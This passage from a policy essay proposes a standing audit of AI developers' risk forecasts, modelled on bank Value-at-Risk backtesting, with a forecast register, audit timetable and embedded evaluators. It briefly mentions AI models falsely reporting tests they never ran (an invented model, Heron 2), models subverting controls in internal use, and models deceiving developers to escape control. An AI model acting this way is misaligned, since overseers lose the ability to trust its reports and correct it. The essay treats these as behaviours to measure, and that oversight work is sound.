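The current rules are stricter about evidence. If a bank can't produce the forecast or the result for a day, that day counts as a breach. Each trading desk must also pass its own test, and a desk with more than 12 breaches in a year at the 99% level has to use a standard formula instead of the bank's model. Countries apply these rules at different times. Britain won't apply them to banks' own models until 1 January 2028, according to HM Treasury, and Bautzer and Wilkes (2026) report in *One thing missing from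 US Basel III proposal* that the American version had no deadline.

### Too cautious in calm years, too optimistic in the crisis

Several studies have found that banks overstate their risk. Pérignon, Deng and Wang (2008), in *Do banks overstate their Value-at-Risk?*, examined Canada's six largest banks over 7,354 trading days. If the banks' forecasts had been accurate, losses would have exceeded them about 74 times, but this happened only twice. Pérignon and colleagues attribute the gap partly to extreme caution and partly to banks underestimating how far gains in one business would offset losses in another. Manganelli (2001), in *Comments on “How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?”*, writes that supervisors punish banks when losses exceed forecasts too often, but not when they do so too rarely.

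*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) found the opposite among large American, European and Canadian banks from 2002 to 2013. When a bank's capital fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more breaches in the next quarter, compared with an average of 0.54. The estimate controls for lasting differences between banks and for shocks that hit all of them in the same quarter.

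The timing of the breaches explains much of the contradiction. An accurate bank should have about 0.63 breaches a quarter. In the data that Begley and colleagues collected, the overall average was close to that, at 0.54, but it was 0.09 from 2002 to 2006, 1.52 from 2007 to 2009, and 0.15 from 2010 to 2013. Banks therefore look too cautious in data from only the first or last period, and reckless in data from only the middle one.

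*An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (O'Brien and Szerszen, 2014) found the same pattern at five large American banks. Before June 2007, the banks' forecasts were roughly twice as large as they needed to be. Nearly all the breaches came in clusters during the crisis, yet over the whole period the breach rates at four of the five banks were statistically indistinguishable from 1%. The journal version, *An evaluation of bank measures for market risk* (O'Brien and Szerszeń, 2017), reports that the banks were too cautious again after the crisis.

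Honest forecasting could produce this pattern. Most of the five banks estimated the next day's losses from past market movements, going back about three years on average. When markets suddenly became more volatile, most of the data still came from calm years, so the forecasts rose too slowly. O'Brien and Szerszen show that a simple statistical model that reacted faster to recent volatility would have had fewer breaches in the crisis, and no clusters of breaches.

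Slow models can't easily explain why breaches followed a fall in a bank's own capital, but a bank that lost money in the crisis may also have held the assets that its model handled worst. To rule this out, Begley and colleagues compared banks close to the line between the green and yellow zones. Banks just inside the yellow zone had almost five times as many breaches in the next quarter as banks just inside the green zone. Their explanation is that a bank in the yellow zone already bears most of the burden of extra scrutiny, so it has less to lose from another breach. The comparison assumes that the quality of banks' models doesn't also change sharply at the line, which seems reasonable.

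Honest and dishonest errors probably both contributed. A bank with plenty of capital loses little by overstating its risk, and doing so avoids the supervisor's attention. A bank short of capital gains more from a low forecast, because it saves capital now and may face the penalty only later, when capital is easier to raise. The penalties therefore did least to deter low forecasts when honest ones mattered most. None of these studies compares banks with and without penalties, so the forecasts might have been even worse if nobody had counted the breaches.

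### How forecasters respond to being scored

Forecasters can easily avoid a bad score by being vague. At Hibernia, the predictions about fishing contained no numbers and proved generally accurate, while the numerical employment forecasts looked very inaccurate. A company that compared the two would learn to leave out the numbers. Noble and Storey add that the approval process discourages companies from admitting uncertainty, because they fear officials will refuse permission.

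Many banks cautiously set their forecasts too high because they had to publish a number. A forecast that is consistently too high can still be informative. Before the crisis, the five American banks' forecasts had some value in predicting how much the next day's results would vary, and someone who knew about the bias could have corrected it by halving them. But if an AI developer rated every model "high" to protect itself, nobody could correct the ratings this way, because they would not distinguish dangerous models from safe ones.

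Forecasters can also choose a flattering measure of the outcome. Value-at-risk covers losses on the positions a bank holds at the end of the day, but banks commonly compared it with results that also included fees and profits from trading during the day. *The Pernicious Effects of Contaminated Data in Risk Management* (Frésard, Pérignon and Wilhelmsson, 2010) examined the annual reports of the world's largest banks. From 2005 to 2008, fewer than 6% tested their models against results that excluded those fees and profits. Those banks had an average of 6.12 breaches, where losses exceeded value-at-risk, against 3.18 for the whole sample.

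The Spanish bank La Caixa published results by both measures. In 2007 it had eight breaches by the clean measure, which put it in the yellow zone, and three by the other, which put it in the green. In 2008 it had five by the clean measure and nine by the other, because its trading during the day had become more volatile. The wrong measure can therefore make a bank look better or worse, but a bank that can choose between the two after the event can always pick the more flattering one. The current Basel rules exclude fees, make banks count breaches by two measures, and use the higher count.

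A bolder step is to change the forecast itself. In January 2012, the value-at-risk of a trading unit at JPMorgan Chase exceeded the bank's internal limit for four days in a row. According to *JPMorgan Chase London Whale C*, a case study, the unit switched on 30 January to a new model that appeared to halve its risk. The bank soon discovered that it had not implemented the new model properly and returned to the old one. Begley and colleagues put the eventual trading loss at about $6.2 billion.

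Changes in method can ruin a record even when nobody intends to hide anything. At Rabbit Lake, a uranium mine in Saskatchewan, the company had about 7,000 samples from two decades of monitoring. But it had changed how it tested fish in 1982, 1984 and 1986, and it discarded the data from 1989 and 1990 because of quality problems. An official panel found few comparable figures on the mine's effect on the fish.

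Finally, a forecaster can stop making forecasts. Banks may use the regulators' standard formula instead of their own models. *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve* (Wood, 2026) reports that BMO and UBS chose the formula, though not necessarily to avoid having their models tested. AI developers have no such formula, but if they found the checks too unpleasant, they could publish system cards with test results and no forecasts.

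### Rewards for accuracy, correction and disclosure

One remedy is to penalise errors in both directions. Under a proper scoring rule, a company that cares only about its score does best by publishing the probability it believes, but other incentives can outweigh the score. Suppose a company believes the chance of a serious incident is 10%, and each percentage point it takes off the published figure is worth $1 million in earlier sales. A regulator charges it $1 billion times its Brier score. Publishing 5% instead of 10% adds $2.5 million to the expected charge but brings in $5 million, so the company gains by understating the risk.

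A charge ten times as large would reduce the most profitable understatement from five percentage points to half a point. But an honest company would then pay $8.1 billion if the incident happened and $100 million if it didn't. Large penalties for inaccuracy therefore punish bad luck, which the Basel Committee wanted to avoid. I think proper scores work better for published comparisons of forecasters than for fines.

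Another remedy is to reduce the penalty for mistakes that developers admit. Begley and colleagues cite a theory by the economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, in which offenders report themselves because they prefer a certain, smaller penalty to the risk of a larger one. If a company has a 20% chance of being caught and would then pay $50 million, it expects to lose $10 million by keeping quiet, so the penalty for prompt correction must be lower than that. This argument supports treating Anthropic leniently for its August correction, since outsiders were unlikely to find out that its contractors had worked without filters.

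The theory is less convincing before a release. Begley and colleagues point out that it ignores that money may be worth more or less to a bank when it reports than when it might be punished. An AI developer about to run out of money or lose its lead to a competitor might similarly accept a large penalty next year to avoid a delay today.

Regulators could also penalize only concealment, and let honest errors appear in the published record without further punishment. This would remove much of the incentive to be vague or alarming, because a company would not be penalized for a forecast that merely turned out wrong. The auditor would also not have to prove that a forecaster had privately expected something else, only that the company had withheld a result it had promised to publish or changed a measure without saying so.

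A company can't conceal what it never measured, however, so this rule on its own would reward developers for not measuring. The Basel rule on missing figures addresses this by counting them as breaches. Under a similar rule, OpenAI's April forecasts for GPT-5.5 would have counted as misses when the company said in July that it could not fairly check them. That would be harsh if the old measurements were faulty, but the company could avoid it by running the old graders alongside the new ones until the outcome window closed.

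## Setting up a standing audit of AI developers' forecasts

A standing audit needs a list of forecasts that nobody can edit unnoticed, fixed dates for checking them, and an auditor who can see the records. I know of no AI developer that has arranged all three. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks outside auditing is valuable but worries that it is premature, because companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. A forecast register would supply some claims of this kind.

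### What goes into the register

A developer can add entries to the register but can't alter or remove them. The entry below, for an invented model called Heron 2, concerns coding sessions in which the model says it ran a test that it never ran.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Deposited | 11 January 2027, the day before release |
| Subject | Heron 2, January version, in the company's coding tool with default safeguards |
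| Quantity | Sessions with a falsely reported test, per 100,000 sessions |
| Forecast | 80, with a 90% chance that the measured rate is between 50 and 130 |
| Baseline | 120, the rate for Heron 1 |
| Measurement | Random sample of 50,000 customer sessions, judged by version 3 of the company's AI grader |
| Outcome window | 12 January to 11 April 2027 |
| Decision affected | Release without a warning to customers, which the company would have added if it had forecast more than 150 |
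| Who holds the data | The company, though an outside evaluator can repeat the count |
| If no count appears | Scored as a miss |
| Outcome | 62 sessions, or 124 per 100,000 |
| Score | Too low by a factor of 1.55 (the baseline was too low by a factor of 1.03) |
| Developer's reply | "Customers gave Heron 2 longer tasks than we had simulated." |

Most of these fields follow the coding scheme for system cards. The decision field is new and shows whether an error mattered. Heron 2 misreported tests more often than the company expected, but a perfect forecast would still have been below 150, so the company would have released the model the same way. The outcome was also inside the stated range, although assuming no change since Heron 1 would have been more accurate than the company's forecast.

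The register should also include yes-or-no premises behind a risk rating, such as "no traffic reaches the model without the blocking filters, apart from the sources listed here". If Anthropic had drawn up that list in February 2026, it might have found the contractors' platforms.

Some forecasts, such as how often a known jailbreak will still work, would help attackers if they were public. The developer can give these to the auditor in a sealed file and publish only the file's hash. When the seal expires, anyone can check the file against the hash. The file should include a long random string, because otherwise an outsider could work out a short forecast by hashing every likely number.

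The developer should also deposit the unredacted version of each risk report. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic put the speed-up of its research at less than a doubling. In the unpublished version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company's best guess was slightly less than a doubling, but it considered a higher figure plausible. The two versions don't contradict each other, but an auditor with only the public one would be scoring a more confident forecast than the company made.

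### From deposit to reply

| Time after release | Step |
|---|---|
| Day before | The developer deposits its forecasts, graders and sampling rules |
| Day 30 | It publishes a provisional count |
| Day 90 | The outcome window closes |
| Day 120 | The developer publishes the final count, and the auditor repeats it |
| Day 150 | The auditor publishes the scores alongside the developer's reply |
| Day 365 | The auditor adds incidents that came to light late, and corrects the scores |

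The developer sees the scores two weeks before publication so that it can point out factual errors and write its reply. The reply can explain a miss but can't change the score. The last step exists because companies often discover incidents months later, as OpenAI did with several from June 2026.

The provisional count matters because developers replace models quickly. A 90-day check of GPT-5.6 would have come too late to inform the release of GPT-6 Astra about eight weeks later, but a 30-day count would have been ready. If the developer updates a model during the window, the new version gets its own entry, and the auditor scores the old version on the sessions collected so far.

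A timetable based on releases leaves out models that only the company's staff use. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. Forecasts about internal models should therefore be due on fixed calendar dates, perhaps one each quarter. One precedent is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot that assessed the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same four weeks.

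### When the measurement has to change

Developers keep improving their graders, and an audit shouldn't stop them. The old and new methods should run side by side on the same sessions until the window closes.

Suppose Heron's developer introduces version 4 of its grader in March. On the same 50,000 sessions, version 3 flags 62 and version 4 flags 93, including 55 that version 3 also flagged. The forecast was about version 3, so its score is based on the 62 sessions version 3 flagged. The developer also publishes the version 4 rate, 186 per 100,000, which is probably closer to what customers experienced. That rate isn't comparable with the warning threshold of 150 per 100,000, because the developer chose the threshold for version 3. The equivalent threshold for version 4 would be about 225.

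The new grader flags 1.5 times as many sessions as the old one, with a 95% range of about 1.3 to 1.8. Applying that ratio to the next model would be risky, because that model might misreport tests in ways that only one of the graders detects. The forecast for Heron 3 should use version 4 from the start, with 186 as its baseline. OpenAI could probably have scored its GPT-5.5 forecasts this way.

Sometimes a developer can't keep using the old method, for instance because it has to delete the conversations. It can then run both graders before the deletion and keep only the counts. If the old grader turns out to be broken, the auditor can void the forecast, but only if the developer asks before anyone has seen the outcome. The voided forecast stays in the register with the reason it was voided.

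### Who could run it

| Auditor | Access needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | None beyond what it has | It has a stake in the result |
| An embedded evaluator | Graders, sampling code and logs, on the company's machines | The company sets the terms |
| A regulator | Legal power to demand counts and unredacted reports | It can use only the powers that the law gives it |
| Academics | The register, published counts and public conversations | They can't verify the counts |

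The developer can run the audit most cheaply, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 study shows that a company may publish unfavorable results about itself. But a developer can stop a voluntary audit at any time. Few companies have promised even to audit their own procedures. Stelling and colleagues assessed twelve safety frameworks and gave seven of them a score of zero for internal audit.

An embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the company, can check the developer's count by drawing a new random sample and running the stored grader on it. To find false alarms in the Heron example, the evaluator would read the 62 flagged sessions. Missed cases are harder to find. If the grader misses one case in every 1,000 sessions, the evaluator would have to read about 3,000 unflagged sessions to have a 95% chance of finding one. The evaluator can test for misses more quickly by adding 100 known cases to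 the sample and counting how many the grader catches.

The evaluator can do all of this on the company's premises and take away only the counts, which protects users' privacy and trade secrets. But users who let a company study their conversations may not have agreed to let outsiders read them, so the privacy terms should mention auditors. Evaluators can also be targets for theft. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to public AI models from it in March and probed its systems in May. It believes they reached nothing sensitive but treated both incidents as near-misses. Its precautions include giving unreleased models animal codenames and letting only the researchers on an evaluation see what the model writes (METR, 2026). An auditor needs access to fewer secrets to check a forecast about a released model, since the check doesn't require the model's weights or any details of its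 training.

I would have the developer count, an embedded evaluator repeat the count, and academics calculate the scores from the public register. A regulator could later make the register compulsory and require every developer to forecast the same list of behaviours, so that their scores are comparable.

### What assessors agreed with Anthropic and OpenAI

Embedded evaluators started work at both companies in late 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish all its evidence because some would help attackers or competitors, so it lets outsiders examine the evidence and publish their conclusions. Anthropic wants evaluators who own none of its equity. Six METR employees got workspace and company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs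 indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic can't veto what they publish.

A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe the two assessors' terms in detail.

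| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | "Employee-like" | Within an agreed scope | A few models, selected tests and past transcripts |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require them | OpenAI can request them, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request them |
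| Other limits on publication | No veto | Employees' statements need OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Right to explain the limits | Yes | Yes | Yes, including which requests OpenAI refused |

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay makes sense for a security hole that attackers could use, but less so for a count of falsely reported tests. An audit agreement should therefore set a maximum delay and let the auditor announce that a result is awaiting publication.

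In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to keep back information that could speed up its competitors. METR was free to disclose this, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. In its March review of the Opus 4.6 report, METR (2026) had also judged Anthropic's redactions by set criteria, including their scope and the reasons given. A forecast audit should adopt both practices, but it will probably need them less often, because competitors can learn little about how to build a model from a misbehaviour rate.

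Critics have mostly objected that OpenAI gives assessors too little access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme but says it gives less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

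I think two of the narrower terms matter more for checking forecasts. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, though it will give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. An internal-only model did most of the damage at Hugging Face. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. An employee's account of what the company privately expected could show whether a wrong forecast was an honest error or strategic misrepresentation. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can report the refusal.

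As far as I know, none of these agreements requires the assessors to compare earlier forecasts with outcomes. Apollo comes close, because the records can contradict one of the claims it will examine, that OpenAI's models have not tried to subvert controls during internal use.

### What the law requires

The main legal texts are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. California and the EU adopted theirs in 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law. The table lists the largest developers' main duties under these texts, though later amendments may have changed some details.

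| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Due to take effect in January 2027 | Voluntary, but one way to comply with the binding AI Act |
| Assessments | Publish summaries with each new frontier model, and send the state summaries about internal use, normally every three months | Much as in California | Send the EU's AI Office a detailed report on each model |
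| Updates | Review the safety framework every year, and publish and justify material changes within 30 days | Much as in California | Update the report if its reasoning no longer holds, and usually every six months for the most capable models |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | First report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
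| False statements | Forbids materially false or misleading ones about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and in good faith | Penalties for false statements | Fines under the AI Act for misleading information given to the Commission |

I know of no provision in any of the three that requires a developer to compare a forecast with its outcome. The EU code comes closest. Companies that sign it must keep monitoring a model after release and revise their report if they have reason to think its case that the risk is acceptable has been seriously undermined. But a company can do that by writing a new assessment, without stating that the old one was wrong. The code also calls for estimates of when a company will reach the next level of risk, but I know of no duty to report how those estimates turned out.

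The incident rules would supply only part of the outcome data. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, and some cases where a model deceives its developer to escape control, so many of the break-ins of 2026 may fall outside it. The law also helps auditors by requiring a company that redacts its published documents to keep the unredacted information for five years.

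### Cost, liability and slow results

An audit could be expensive. METR's unpaid assessment of Anthropic's research took about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks and included some fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). But METR had to work out how to measure the pace of research, which is much harder than repeating a count with an existing grader. If grading one session costs a cent, grading the 50,000 sessions in the Heron example would cost $500. Staff time would cost more, mainly for reading flagged sessions and settling disputes.

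Developers may also fear that lawyers will use a failed forecast against them. SB 53 does not treat an honest and reasonable forecast that proves wrong as a forbidden false statement. But Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million under the law for each violation of its own framework, and that it is unclear what counts as a violation. A cautious company could therefore put only the duty to publish outcomes into its framework and keep the forecast numbers in the register. Missing a forecast would then not breach the framework, though hiding the outcome would. The company could still face other lawsuits, and fear of them may lead it to make vague forecasts or none. I think this is the strongest objection to a voluntary register. A law could address it by stating that a missed forecast is not in itself evidence of wrongdoing.

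The results will also come slowly. Provisional counts can inform the next release, but a few forecasts can't show whether a company is biased.

A small first version could test these objections. A developer would choose one released model and one product, and deposit five forecasts. Four would predict rates it already has graders for, including the rate of at least one serious behaviour. The fifth would list all traffic that runs without filters. An evaluator who already works at the company would repeat the counts after 90 days. At four releases a year, the register would hold 20 forecasts after the first year. OpenAI already has the simulations, graders and embedded assessors, so it would mainly have to promise, before it knows the counts, to publish them.
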